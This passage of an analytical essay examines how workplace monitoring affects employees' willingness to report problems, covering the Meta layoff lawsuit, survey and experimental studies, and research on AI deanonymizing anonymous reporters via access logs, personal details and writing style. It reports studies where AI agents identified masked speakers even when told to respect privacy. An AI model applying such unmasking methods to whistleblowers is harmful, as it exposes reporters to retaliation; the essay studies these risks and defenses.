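- dashboards of how many tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, each employee used
- AI-assisted performance reviews.

All 26 had taken protected leave, such as for illness or a new child. They argue in their complaint that an employee on leave cannot accumulate many of these scores, so Meta's method disproportionately selected people who had been away.

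Meta denies this. "Workforce management and organizational decisions were and are made by people, not AI," it told the Associated Press (Ortutay and Olson, 2026, *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers*). A Meta human resources director told the court that business leaders had chosen whom to lay off based on job level, past performance ratings, tenure, location, function, skills and the efficiency of reporting lines. Meta also denies considering employees' AI usage when selecting people for layoffs or reviewing their performance.

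Even if people made every layoff decision, they could have relied on AI indirectly by using past performance ratings that software had shaped. Nobody has publicly shown that this happened. The complaint mentions keystrokes, but that doesn't establish that data from the Model Capability Initiative fed into the layoffs. Meta announced the initiative and the layoffs in the same month, which would have left little time to build up scores on most employees.

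On July 17, Judge William Orrick refused to halt the layoffs. He found "serious questions" about the merits of the case but no irreparable harm from most of the losses. Private arbitration could later compensate people for lost pay, insurance and shares. He treated four employees with Meta-sponsored visas separately, because they might have to leave the country if they could not find another sponsor within 60 days. His order, quoted in Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*, called that harm more than "speculation". He ordered Meta to explain why it had chosen these four for layoffs.

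The ruling did not establish how Meta picked people. Orrick said he had to accept the company's account because the plaintiffs had no evidence to rebut it: "they were not in the rooms where it happened." Wiessner, in *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you...*, describes this as a general problem for workers. Many workers have also agreed to arbitration, where confidentiality can prevent evidence from one case from being used in the next. The plaintiffs' lawyers have publicly asked current and former Meta employees to tell them how the company used AI, so the case may depend on whether insiders speak up.

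At a hearing on August 24, Orrick said that the 26 were unlikely to win an injunction to preserve their jobs and benefits, according to *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration* (Miller, 2026). The record did not persuade him that they would probably succeed. He thought their claims were better suited to arbitration, where they can seek an independent audit of the layoff decisions.

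### Call scoring at Co-op Legal Services

Co-op Legal Services, a British firm that advises customers on wills, probate and estates, uses AI built on OpenAI's technology to record customer calls and score them against more than 50 criteria, according to Tech Times UK's *'You Are Being Watched'* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. Managers receive pass-or-fail results that they can use to assess staff. The firm also uses the data to look for ways to increase sales. It had introduced the system within the couple of months before the October article, and the system affects dozens of employees.

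Co-op confirms that AI lets it review every customer conversation. It says the technology supports quality and coaching and does not make decisions. An employee told the Guardian that, unlike occasional compliance checks, the system covers "absolutely every word that you say". Co-op and the employee disagree about whether this level of coverage is good for staff. None of the reported evidence shows that Co-op has disciplined anyone over a score.

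### Listening and monitoring

Employers have ordinary reasons to keep such records. They need to catch intruders and stop data theft. The same logs can also help them find leakers, as OpenAI has reportedly tried to do. Some employers must be able to show that staff gave customers legally required information. Co-op wants consistent service, and Meta wanted training data. A company may collect data for one of these reasons and later find another use for it.

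Granger distinguishes listening from monitoring. Listening is disclosed, aggregated and free of penalties, as when a company tells staff it will extract general themes from the chat at a quarterly webinar. Monitoring is often secret and often has negative consequences for people who misbehave. Both are monitoring in the broader sense of collecting data electronically for any purpose, and Qualtrics has a commercial interest in making listening acceptable. Staff can still use the distinction to ask whether their employer discloses the collection, aggregates the data and penalizes anyone because of it.

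Real systems can fall between the two. Co-op's staff know about the scoring, but it covers individual calls, and managers can use the results to assess people. Meta told its employees about the Model Capability Initiative and promised to use the data only for AI training, yet it collected detailed records that colleagues could open. Granger also recommends combining behavioral data, surveys and written comments to predict who will perform well or leave. Predicting which person will leave requires data about that person, so an employer that follows this advice must collect more than aggregated themes.

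An insurer's software has to process what each claims handler wrote before it can report that "claims staff are worried about the new agent". If the insurer keeps the original messages, a manager who dislikes the summary may be able to look up who wrote them. A promise to report only themes therefore doesn't protect handlers unless the insurer also deletes the messages or prevents managers from seeing them.

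## What monitoring does to speaking up

If managers can look up who wrote a message, the claims handler has a reason to keep quiet about the rejected claims. Whether monitoring silences people in practice is much less certain. *Tensions in algorithmic HRM*, a study of food-delivery workers, notes that researchers know relatively little about how automated personnel systems affect whether workers stay silent. Two surveys published in 2026 measured speaking up under algorithmic management, where software assigns, tracks and evaluates work. One linked monitoring to less speaking up, while the other linked algorithmic control to more.

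### Two surveys with opposite results

For *Will Employees Still Speak up Under Algorithmic Management?* (2026), researchers at Beijing Jiaotong University surveyed 351 employees of the Chinese delivery company Meituan and their supervisors. The employees were couriers, station staff and administrators in Beijing and Weihai. They first rated how much software directed, scheduled and monitored their work and gave them feedback. Two weeks later, they rated how responsible they felt for improving things at work. After another two weeks, their supervisors rated how much each employee spoke up.

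Employees who reported more monitoring felt less responsible for improving things (a coefficient of −0.52), and those who felt less responsible spoke up less. Through this route, each extra point of monitoring was associated with a score 0.13 to 0.20 lower on voice, meaning speaking up. If these figures are points on the study's seven-point scales, an employee who rated monitoring two points higher than a colleague would score about a third of a point lower on voice. The link was stronger among people who believed that outside forces determine what happens to them at work. Feedback from software, by contrast, was associated with more responsibility and more voice.

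This suggests that monitoring could silence people without frightening them. In the decision rule, it might lower B, the value the speaker places on a fix. A handler who thinks of the claims system as something other people run and check may see the eleven rejections as someone else's problem.

But the survey cannot show that monitoring caused the silence. Software that monitors people closely often tells them what to do as well, and the researchers tested each function in a separate calculation. The result for monitoring may therefore partly reflect the effect of taking orders from an app. Supervisors could rate only what they had heard, so an employee who took a warning to head office might have counted as silent. The sample question on speaking up is about recommendations, which are less risky than warnings. Station managers also handed out and collected the paper questionnaires, which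 may have made some employees cautious about criticizing the system.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Voice in the algorithmic era*, surveyed 260 Chinese food-delivery riders and ride-hailing drivers. Those who perceived more algorithmic control said they spoke up more (a correlation of 0.46). Perceived fairness accounted for almost all of this association. Workers who perceived more control tended to think the platform treated them fairly, and workers who thought so said they spoke up more. The researchers suggest that clear standards and consistently enforced rewards and penalties can make a platform seem fair.

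This survey is weaker than the Meituan one. Each worker rated everything in a single questionnaire, so people who tend to agree with any statement would have scored high on both control and voice. Only four of the eleven questions about control concerned tracking. One statement used to measure fairness was that the worker had been able to express views about the platform's procedures. This is close to a measure of voice, so some of the link between fairness and voice is built into the questions.

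Liang and colleagues also interviewed 22 workers, many of whom considered feedback useless. One driver had mostly stopped answering the company's surveys, and another sometimes didn't bother to phone because problems never got solved. In the study's own survey, perceived fairness was clearly linked to speaking up more among workers who thought the platform valued their suggestions, but the link was weaker and not statistically significant among those who didn't. Even workers who accept monitoring may stay silent if they expect nothing to change.

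Two interview studies of food couriers agree with the Meituan survey. *Tensions in algorithmic HRM* argues that algorithmic systems can foster "enforced silence". Kougiannou and Mendonça (2021), in *Breaking the managerial silencing of worker voice in platform capitalism*, found that delivery companies' heavy reliance on algorithms and an app drove couriers to silence, although technology also helped them organize their own network. In both cases, software had largely replaced the managers. The couriers may have been silent because they had nobody to talk to, whereas the claims handler still has a manager, even if in another city.

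The Meituan survey deserves more weight than the one by Liang and colleagues because it used separate raters and dates. Together with the courier studies, it makes a modest silencing effect more likely than not. But all the evidence comes from platform work, and none of it measures how often people warn of serious harm.

### A committee that learned it was on the record

A natural experiment at the U.S. Federal Reserve offers better evidence of cause and effect. Staff had long taped the interest-rate committee's meetings to help them write the minutes. Members knew about the taping but believed staff then destroyed the tapes. In 1993, under pressure from Congress, the committee agreed to publish full transcripts, and it later settled on a five-year delay.

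Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, compared what members said before and after this change, using meetings from 1989 to 1997. At each meeting the chairman, Alan Greenspan, proposed an interest rate and the other members responded aloud before the official vote. After 1993, members were less likely to voice disagreement with his proposal, even when the researchers accounted for economic conditions. Their votes, which the committee had always published, did not change. This is consistent with publicity, rather than a change in members' opinions, explaining the drop in voiced disagreement. Meade and Stasavage also observe that members spoke off the cuff less and read out more prepared statements.

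In *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations*, Gardner and Woolley (2017) question whether publishing transcripts suppressed disagreement. They point out that the drop in disagreement was small, that members had rarely disagreed with Greenspan anyway, and that newer members were more moderate. They also measured the share of sentences containing words associated with reasoning in every transcript from 1978 to 2007. The share rose from 14.3 percent before publication to 18.6 percent afterwards, but the rise had begun when Greenspan became chairman in 1987. Once they accounted for leadership and other factors, publication made no significant difference.

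The two findings are compatible. A member can give excellent reasons for agreeing with the chairman, so a count of reasoning words is a poor measure of dissent. LSE's *Greater transparency at the Fed has led to better informed though sterile internal debate* explains why both effects are plausible. People whose words will become public have reason both to prepare more carefully and to conform. A handler who knows a message will stay on file might likewise document the eleven cases thoroughly or not write at all.

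The change in 1993 was that outsiders would eventually read members' words. Greenspan was in the room both before and after, so members had no new reason to fear being heard by their boss. The handler is more worried about the boss, who may be able to search the messages immediately and who influences the handler's pay. This could make the effect larger at an insurer than at the Federal Reserve, but we cannot confirm that from the transcripts.

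Written records cannot show whether an objection missing from them was raised elsewhere. A committee member could have raised it privately before the meeting, and a claims handler at an insurer could phone a manager to warn about an AI agent instead of writing. The call might still get the agent corrected, but the handler would have no proof of having given the warning, and nobody else at the insurer could find it later.

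### Stress, resentment and rule-breaking

Most research on monitoring doesn't measure whether employees speak up. Ravid and colleagues (2022) and others have pooled the results of many earlier studies in meta-analyses. According to *The algorithmic management paradox*, this work links electronic monitoring to more stress and lower job satisfaction, while the evidence that it improves performance is limited and depends on the setting. Scientific American reports that a 2025 review by the psychologist Cornelius König also found little sign of better performance.

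These findings are a reason to doubt the business case for monitoring, but they are little help in predicting whether staff will give warnings. A stressed handler may be too tired to write up eleven cases, and a dissatisfied one might complain more or look for another job.

Monitoring can also make employees more likely to break rules, according to "Stripped of Agency", a paper by Chase Thiel and colleagues that Tech Newsday's *Surveillance In The Workplace Can Be Counterproductive, Study Shows* (2022) describes. The idea in the title resembles the Meituan result. If close monitoring makes people feel less responsible for their own conduct, it may also weaken the sense of duty that leads some of them to report a problem. But rule-breaking is a poor measure of silence, because an employee who ignores a confidentiality rule to warn a regulator is breaking a rule by speaking up.

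Another explanation for misbehavior under monitoring is reactance, the urge to resist when something seems to restrict one's freedom. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites Yost and colleagues, who found that electronic surveillance provokes reactance and that employees who feel more reactance are more inclined to misbehave. Reactance could lead employees to protest openly as easily as to keep a sullen silence.

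*Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) found that some people protest when they are monitored. In one experiment, 157 students brainstormed ideas for a theme park over Zoom while a research assistant or a supposed AI system watched. After three minutes, the observer told them they weren't producing enough ideas. Students who thought an AI was watching criticized the surveillance more than those watched by the research assistant, and they performed worse on the task that followed. A similar experiment with 117 people had the same result.

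The students complained about being watched, and they risked nothing by doing so. Employees sometimes protest against monitoring even at some risk to themselves, as Meta's staff did when they petitioned against keystroke recording. But an employee can object to monitoring and still keep quiet about a faulty product. Schlund and Zitek's experiments also had no group that worked unobserved, so they cannot show whether being watched makes people speak up more or less.

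Records that organizations keep to make AI systems more transparent and accountable may have side effects too. *Accountability Capture* (2025) surveyed people about such records. Some respondents said that employees had become "less active with their work", or depressed and less focused, because of an "Orwellian feeling". Others mentioned using the records to track employees who might "go rogue". These are impressions, and the survey did not measure how staff behaved. Still, they suggest that if the insurer logs every decision to overrule the claims agent so that it can later explain the outcome to a regulator, the log may discourage handlers from overruling the agent.

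### AI as the listener

Some people may find it easier to raise a problem with software than with a manager. Wang, Sun and colleagues, in *Voice to algorithmic leader instead of human leaders*, tested this in three experiments. Chinese adults imagined working for either a human boss or an AI system named Leaoid. Both kinds of boss controlled things such as tasks, appraisals and pay, and asked staff for their opinions. In one scenario, a factory worker thinks a work process designed by the boss is unclear and slows everyone down. Participants rated how willing they would be to speak up, from 1 to 9.

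| Experiment by Wang and colleagues | Participants | AI boss | Human boss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: factory, driving and sales jobs | 186 | 7.13 | 6.70 |
| Second: badly divided work | 99 | 7.15 | 6.26 |
| Second: conflict between colleagues | 99 | 6.96 | 6.63 (no significant difference) |
| Third: a flawed investment plan | 453 | 7.26 | 6.96 |

The AI boss had a modest advantage of about 0.3 standard deviations in the third and largest experiment, so the two groups overlapped heavily. Participants in that experiment also considered the AI boss fairer and felt safer speaking to it, and these perceptions statistically accounted for almost all of the difference. The handler's warning is about how the agent reads an insurance policy, so it is closer to the work problems than to the conflict between colleagues.

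However, participants only imagined the situation, and most said they would speak up to either boss. Real employees are often more reluctant, as the interviews by Milliken and colleagues showed. An invitation to comment also makes speaking up easier, since without one the handler would have to start the conversation.

A bigger problem is that Leaoid was the boss, whereas an AI listener at a real company is more likely to pass what staff tell it to a human manager. Raveendhran and Fast (2021) ran five experiments on a related question and found that people more readily accepted having their behavior tracked when only software did it than when humans were involved. They worried less that someone would judge them. If the same worry explains why people open up to an AI listener, they may become more guarded once they learn that a manager reads the conversations. The insurer cannot promise that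 nobody will read them, because somebody has to read the warning to correct the claims agent.

Tamme and Levin's proposed trial would test real conversations over three to six months. The consulting firm's existing surveys could collect much more feedback. In 2025, 60 percent of consultants responded, and in a sample month only about 19 percent of surveys contained a written comment. Tamme and Levin plan to count each consultant's suggestions and separate new ideas from warnings, which may show whether an AI listener brings out more of the messages people find hardest to deliver.

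The researchers also acknowledge that employees may regard such listening as surveillance. The trial might not reveal how much this matters, because consultants who know that the researchers will link their answers to their performance ratings could hold back whether they are talking to an AI agent or filling in a survey. Comparing the two groups would then not show how much both held back.

### When records help the reporter

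Monitoring can also make a warning more credible. With access to the call recordings, the handler could show that eleven customers mentioned an old pipe and that the agent classed each case as wear. A manager would find that harder to dismiss than a general complaint that the agent is too strict. If the insurer later denied having known about the fault, a dated message would prove otherwise. If the handler's scores fell sharply in the week after the report, the records could help show retaliation.

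One delivery rider described this kind of protection to Liang and colleagues. When a customer complained, the platform investigated the individual case, with call recordings available, and penalized the rider only if the rider was at fault. Without a recording, the outcome might have depended on whom the platform preferred to believe.

But employees benefit only if they can get the records. A ride-hailing driver told the same researchers that customer service sometimes could not produce valid evidence of an alleged violation and even cited "internal secrets". The employees who sued Meta over its layoffs had a similar problem because the company held the information about how it had chosen them.

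Records can also be false. Another rider said a station manager put an order that was about to run late under the rider's name and told the rider to confirm the delivery, although the customer had not received it. The delivery record showed that the order had arrived, but the customer complained and the platform fined the rider.

An employer can also use accurate records against an employee who reports a problem. In *Breaking the silence*, a study of workplace mistreatment, an interviewee recalls a colleague who reported a supervisor for verbal abuse. Afterwards "every small mistake was documented", the colleague's performance rating dropped and the company passed them over for promotion. The interviewee said nobody reported anything after that. The supervisor apparently began collecting evidence after the report. With a year of recorded calls, a manager could find an employee's old mistakes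 in minutes. Recordings might also help the employee show that colleagues had made similar mistakes without consequences, but only if the employer hands over the colleagues' records.

Whether the handler benefits overall depends on how much the records change each side of the decision rule. Suppose, using the earlier numbers, that logging raises the perceived chance of retaliation from 5 to 10 percent. The evidence in the logs would then have to raise the chance of a fix from 30 to more than 45 percent for speaking up to remain worthwhile. Good evidence might do that at an insurer that takes complaints seriously, but probably not at one where managers ignore them.

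Software that reviews every call might also find the burst-pipe claims without anyone reporting them, but this works best for honest errors. An executive who deliberately configured the agent to reject valid claims might also decide what the software looks for and who sees the results. A log of every change to the agent's rules would show who gave that instruction, which recordings of handlers' calls would not. The log would also reveal much less about what handlers think, so it might improve accountability without discouraging them from speaking.

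### Which features of monitoring matter

In experiments, people's reactions to monitoring depend partly on its stated purpose. Schlund and Zitek asked 814 people to imagine working in a call center. AI monitoring reduced their sense of autonomy less, and they were less inclined to resist it, when the employer presented it as a way to help them develop rather than to evaluate them. Announcing an evaluation usually implies consequences for pay or promotion, so the experiment doesn't show whether people object to evaluation itself or to its possible consequences.

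A survey of blue-collar workers at 29 organizations in Germany did not find the same benefit (Siegel, König and Jörg, 2025, *An expanded view on electronic monitoring*). Workers who reported more kinds of monitoring were more stressed, and the survey found no sign that a helpful purpose weakened this link. People in an experiment probably take the employer's explanation at face value, while workers can compare it with what their employer has done before. However, the survey had only about 13 workers per organization, so it could have missed a modest effect.

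It is similarly uncertain whether staff participation reduces the harm from monitoring. Siegel and colleagues found no clear benefit from supervisors who involve staff in decisions, or from an influential works council, the elected body that represents employees in many German companies. They cite two laboratory studies in which participation reduced the harm, but doubt that the results carry over to workplaces, where employees rarely have much say over monitoring systems. The German survey might also understate what works councils achieve. Employers there must involve the council when they introduce monitoring, so some councils may have kept out the most intrusive systems before the survey took place. Many other countries give employee representatives rights to information, consultation or joint decisions about monitoring, according to *Contested Transparency* by Belloc, Burdin and colleagues.

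Fairness and trust probably help. Thiel and colleagues found that a sense of fairness can reduce the effect of monitoring on rule-breaking. Brinson, Amini and colleagues surveyed 633 people for *Electronic performance monitoring* (2024) and found that those who trusted their employer viewed monitoring more favorably. This association was stronger than the one between reactance and a negative view. But an employer cannot create trust by announcing it, and people may trust their employer because it treated them well the last time they raised a problem.

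The evidence on who can see the data is more consistent. In a 2025 study, Wolff, Niessen and colleagues had 886 people respond to scenarios about monitoring at work. When managers could see the data, participants felt a greater invasion of privacy, became more anxious about being evaluated and were less willing to accept the monitoring, according to FAU's *How social context can change perceptions of electronic performance monitoring*, a summary from the researchers' university. The result fits Raveendhran and Fast's finding that people worry about human judgment. It is reasonable to infer that this anxiety makes people less likely to speak up, but neither study measured whether anyone held back a warning.

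If the insurer wants to hear more warnings, restricting managers' access to handlers' messages and call transcripts is therefore a better first step than rewording its explanation of why it collects them. It could test whether the restriction works by introducing it in half of its claims teams, chosen at random, and counting the warnings from each half over the following year.

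## How AI can identify an anonymous reporter

The claims handler could send the warning anonymously, but that would lower the chance of retaliation only if the insurer couldn't work out who wrote it. Deanonymization means identifying who wrote or supplied anonymous material.

AI makes it easy to look for three kinds of clue that can expose an anonymous reporter: access to the information, personal details in the text, and writing style. If a claims handler lists eleven claim numbers in a report, the insurer can check who opened all eleven files. A phrase such as "in my nine years here" rules out newer staff. An unusual spelling or frequent semicolons may match someone's old emails.

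### How the clues add up

Suppose an analyst at the insurer's head office sends the board an anonymous warning that an executive had the agent configured to reject valid claims. The analyst cites a file, describes a meeting and quotes a figure for the expected savings. Forty people could open the file, 12 of them attended the meeting, and 5 of those 12 also saw the figure. If nothing else distinguishes the five, each has a 20 percent chance of being the author.

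The insurer then compares the warning with emails from the five, and the style fits one of them eight times better than it fits each of the others. When a style fits one of n people r times better than each of the rest, that person's probability of being the author is

r / (r + n − 1)

With r = 8 and n = 5, the probability is 8/12, or 67 percent.

| What the analyst reveals | People who fit | Chance for each, ignoring style | Chance for the person whose style fits best |
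|---|---|---|---|
| The file | 40 | 2.5% | 17% |
| The file and the meeting | 12 | 8% | 42% |
| The file, the meeting and the figure | 5 | 20% | 67% |

Neither clue would settle the matter alone. Style without the meeting and the figure gives 17 percent, and access without style gives 20 percent.

Even at 67 percent, an insurer that punished the most likely author would punish an innocent person one time in three. The true probability may be lower, because one of the five might have told a colleague, who then wrote the warning. If there is a 20 percent chance of that, and the colleague's style fits no better than that of the other four, the probability for the main suspect falls to about 60 percent. The insurer might also count the same clue twice. After it has used the savings figure to narrow the list, software could rate the analyst's style as a close match partly because the analyst often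 writes about savings.

Still, a manager can retaliate on suspicion alone, and the reporter knows this. At the handler's original stakes (10 for a fix, 40 for retaliation), a 10 percent chance of retaliation was enough to deter a warning. Suppose the analyst has the same stakes and would face that risk after signing a report. If anonymity cuts the chance of identification to 20 percent, the expected loss, including effort, falls from 4.5 to 1.3, which is less than the expected gain of 3, so the analyst writes. If a style comparison raises the chance of identification to 67 percent, the expected loss is about 3.2 and the analyst stays silent.

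### OpenAI's reported search for leakers

OpenAI reportedly uses a custom version of ChatGPT to look for people who leak information. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, the company's security team gives it the text of a news article about OpenAI's internal affairs. The tool can search internal documents and employees' Slack messages and email. It looks for files or channels that contain the published information and shows who had access to them.

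The account comes from a single report in The Information, which cited one unnamed person. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way or what makes this version of ChatGPT special. The Decoder speculates that it may build on an internal data-analysis agent that OpenAI's engineers have described publicly.

The reported method relies on who had access to the information, which makes sense for news articles because little of the source's own style survives the journalist's writing. An anonymous warning to a board or an ethics hotline is in the person's own words, so an employer could use style as well. Nothing in the account suggests that OpenAI has searched for people who wrote internal complaints. But the same kind of search would work on a complaint, and equally well whether the person had leaked a product plan or warned of a danger.

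### Naming the people behind online accounts

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI can identify people from their online posts in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose identities they knew because the users had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A language model summarized each user's posts and removed names, account handles and other direct identifiers. An AI agent with web access then either named someone or declined to guess.

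The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338 profiles, or 67 percent. It gave a wrong name in 25 cases, so 90 percent of the names it offered were right. Each profile cost between $1 and $4 and took the agent minutes, while a human investigator could need hours. Lermen and colleagues argue that AI mostly uses the same signals a skilled investigator would notice, and that the difference is the low cost. An employer that would never have paid an investigator to trace a complaint about a claims tool might spend $4 to have an agent do it.

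The researchers acknowledge that these 338 people were easier to identify than most anonymous authors. People who link to their LinkedIn page have little reason to hide details about themselves, and the edited profiles still mentioned details such as institutions and interests. In a harder test, the agent worked from partly redacted interviews in which scientists had described their research to Anthropic. It identified 9 of 33 scientists and got 2 wrong, though the researchers had to judge the matches themselves.

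A short warning written at work differs from an online profile in several ways, some of which make it easier for the employer to identify the writer. The employer has far fewer candidates to search. When Lermen and colleagues matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts, again at 90 percent precision, they found 68 percent of the matches among 1,000 candidates and 55 percent among 89,000. The employer also has more text by each candidate, often years of email.

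But the warning itself may be only a page long. In another test, the researchers split each film fan's Reddit posts into two sets and tried to match them. They matched 3 percent of people whose two sets had one film in common and 48 percent of those with ten or more. So a large archive of someone's email is of limited use if the warning contains only one or two details to match against it.

Coworkers also tend to write about the same things. The method used by Lermen and colleagues relies mainly on what people discuss, so it would distinguish a beekeeper in Oslo from a programmer in Texas more easily than it would distinguish five claims handlers who all write about water damage. An employer or a reporter therefore can't use the results to estimate how often a search inside one department would succeed.

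### Short texts and well-known authors

The closest test of short texts is *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tried to match anonymous conversations with AI systems to users whose earlier conversations they already had. Users typically wrote only about 50 words per conversation. Among people using AI to write code, the researchers could identify 50 to 75 percent from at least one conversation, compared with at most about 10 percent of general chatbot users.

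This test was easier than identifying a reporter for two reasons. Each user usually had several conversations, and one correct match was enough, whereas a reporter may write only once. A reporter who answers an investigator's follow-up questions, however, gives the employer more text to compare. Programmers also tend to return to the same project, which probably helped link their conversations even though the researchers had removed file paths and project names.

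AI can also identify the wrong person. Pham and colleagues set their threshold so that they wrongly matched up to 10 percent of the people who were not on file. If a reporter had left and the employer had deleted their emails, a search with the same error rate could lead the employer to blame someone who still works there.

AI models can identify some people without any archive. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave AI models a single text and asked who wrote it, with no web access, list of candidates or writing samples. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55 percent of 15,000 anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor their authors' names had been public. Across the texts in the study, the model was right 87 percent of the time when it reported at least 25 percent confidence.

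This works only for authors whose writing the model has probably seen in training. Claude Opus 5.5 named the author of fewer than 2 percent of texts by people it had rated completely unfamiliar. The claims handler, who has perhaps published nothing, is fairly safe from this method. A safety researcher at an AI company with dozens of papers and a blog could be identified by anyone with the text and a chatbot subscription, including colleagues with no access to company records. Desai and colleagues also found that models rarely refuse to answer.

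An AI model is much more likely to identify a writer it does not know if it has samples of that person's writing. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) asked an AI agent to list 20 possible authors of a news article. The list included the true author 1.2 percent of the time when the agent relied on web searches and its own knowledge, and 78 percent of the time when it had a database of journalists' earlier work. The agent used GPT-4.1, which is now an old model, and current models would probably do better in both cases. Similarly, *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026) gave models the names of possible authors but no samples of their writing. With 15 names, one model picked the right one 7.3 percent of the time, which is about the same as guessing.

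An employer's email archive is the kind of database that made it possible to identify the journalists. But none of these studies tested one, and work email may reveal less about style than a news article does, because much of it is short, formulaic or drafted by AI.

### Removing style and blurring details

The same technology can help reporters hide. In *I Am No One* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026), a small language model used five samples to describe an author's habits, including sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation, then rewrote other texts by that author to suppress them. Rewriting made it harder for separate software to attribute the texts. The software's score, where 100 is perfect, fell from 66 to 26 for blog posts by 10 authors, and from 77 to 21 for reviews by 9. Ordinary paraphrasing, with no description of the author's habits, lowered the scores to 37 and 29.

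An opponent who expects rewriting can recover some of the loss. When Khan and colleagues retrained the attribution software on rewritten reviews, its score rose to 35. Rewriting can also weaken the message. One blogger's article on "human stupidity" became one about "human behavior patterns". If a rewriting tool changed "the pipe burst suddenly" to "the pipe failed", the handler's warning would lose the fact that makes the claims valid.

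Other researchers found that rewriting gave less protection. Pham and colleagues tested several rewriting tools, including one that also replaced names with placeholders, and none meaningfully changed how many users they could identify. Desai and colleagues found that rewriting with AI helps only partly. The results probably differ because Pham and colleagues matched texts mainly by meaning, which a good rewrite has to preserve, while Khan and colleagues designed their method to hide style. Rewriting should therefore help most among coworkers who write about the same subjects, because style is one of the few things that distinguish them.

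A reporter who tries this with the company's own AI assistant may leave a draft of the warning in its logs, next to their name. Chatbot use can come up in an investigation. It is part of the allegations against an engineer charged over a plan to make secret recordings at OpenAI, according to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company*, though that case concerns an alleged crime, not a warning.

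Other tools blur identifying details, for example by replacing "the Leeds office" with "a regional office". Staufer and colleagues built one for whistleblowers in 2024. Current AI agents can often identify people despite simple versions of this blurring. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested agents on interview transcripts in which names and similar details had been masked. At least one of the agents identified the speaker in 85 percent of a sample. A single agent would have succeeded less often, but an employer could try several. Instructing the agents to respect privacy stopped some of them from naming anyone, but those agents still found the right person in up to 62 percent of transcripts.

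More thorough editing may work better. Lermen and colleagues describe an earlier study by Nyffenegger and colleagues in which even the best language models of the time struggled to identify people in anonymized court decisions. But an investigator may need the details that a reporter removes.

### What rewriting cannot hide

Both kinds of tool change only the text. If rewriting left the analyst's style only twice as good a match as each of the others', the probability that the analyst wrote the report would drop from 67 to 33 percent. If it erased the style completely, the probability would still be 20 percent, because only five people had seen the file, the meeting and the figure. The insurer's records may narrow the list further. Forty people could open the file, but a log might show that only nine did, and the analyst cannot edit that log. The timing of an investigation can also reveal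 who the reporter is.

The analyst could leave out the meeting and the figure, which would put all 40 people back on the list. With the style erased, this would cut the chance of identification from 20 to 2.5 percent. At the stakes used earlier, that reduction is worth 0.7 to the analyst, as much as a 7-percentage-point increase in the chance of a fix. The detailed warning has a 30 percent chance of getting the agent corrected, so the analyst would do better to include the details if the vaguer warning had less than a 23 percent chance. A board that receives a claim of misconduct with no meeting and no figure may well have nothing to check, so leaving them out could easily lower the chance of a fix by more than 7 points.

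Employers can protect some reporters by giving more people access to the information behind a report. Suppose the insurer showed all 200 people in its claims division a monthly count of rejected water-damage claims, with the reason for each rejection but no customer names. If the style of an anonymous warning based only on those figures fitted one person eight times better than anyone else, that person would still have just a 4 percent chance of being the author. More people could also notice the fault. Wider access would help the handler far more than the analyst, whose evidence came from a meeting that an executive had good reason to keep small.

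## Surveys that let staff deny having complained

An employer may be able to identify who wrote an anonymous warning from its style and details. A "yes" on a survey has no such clues, but survey software often stores it next to a name, so anyone who obtains the file can see who complained. Garbling means deliberately adding random false answers to a set of reports. People who complained can then plausibly deny it, because any recorded complaint could be one of the false answers.

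### Warner's spinner

Stanley Warner, in *Randomized Response* (1965), proposed using a spinner to create this doubt. Suppose the insurer wants to know what share of its staff have seen the claims agent reject a valid claim. Each person gets a spinner that lands on "I have seen this" three times in four and on "I have not seen this" otherwise. They spin it out of the interviewer's sight and say only whether the statement it lands on is true. The interviewer hears "yes" or "no" without knowing which statement the answer is about.

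If r is the true share and p is the chance that the spinner points to the first statement, the share who say "yes" is

y = rp + (1 − r)(1 − p)

which gives r = (y + p − 1)/(2p − 1). With p at 0.75 and r at 0.06, 28 percent of staff say "yes", and the formula recovers the 6 percent. Only 16 percent of those who say "yes" have actually seen a valid claim rejected. The protection makes the estimate less precise. When half the population belongs to the group of interest, Warner calculates, this spinner needs about 400 people to match the precision of 100 honest direct answers.

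The method works only if people obey the spinner. A "yes" still looks more suspicious than a "no", since only 2 percent of those who say "no" have seen a valid claim rejected. Staff with nothing to report may therefore say "no" whatever the spinner shows, and if they all do, everyone who still says "yes" has a real complaint. In *Sex, Lies*, Chuang, Dupas and colleagues (2021) tested randomized response and a similar method in surveys on sexual and reproductive health in Cameroon and Côte d'Ivoire, and found that many people apparently did not follow the instructions. *The Social Desirability Atlas*, a review by Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025), reports that such methods sometimes fail to make answers more accurate and can confuse people.

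### Letting the system add the false answers

Hard garbling takes the randomization out of the respondent's hands. The system records every "yes" as "yes" and also turns a fixed random share g of the "no" answers into "yes". If r is the share of people who really complain, then

recorded rate = r + (1 − r)g

and therefore

r = (recorded rate − g)/(1 − g)

Suppose g is 0.2 and 6 percent of staff complain. The system also records a fifth of the other 94 percent as complaining, which adds 18.8 percentage points and brings the recorded rate to 24.8 percent. The insurer can recover the true rate by calculating (0.248 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.06, but if a manager looks up one person's recorded "yes", there is only a 24 percent chance that the person really complained.

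This protection makes the insurer's estimate less precise. If it surveys 500 people chosen at random from a larger workforce, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is about 2.4 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for honest direct answers. It would have to survey about 2,600 people to match that precision. But people may not answer honestly when asked directly. If two-thirds of those with a complaint deny it, the direct survey will show 2 percent instead of 6, and surveying more people won't correct that.

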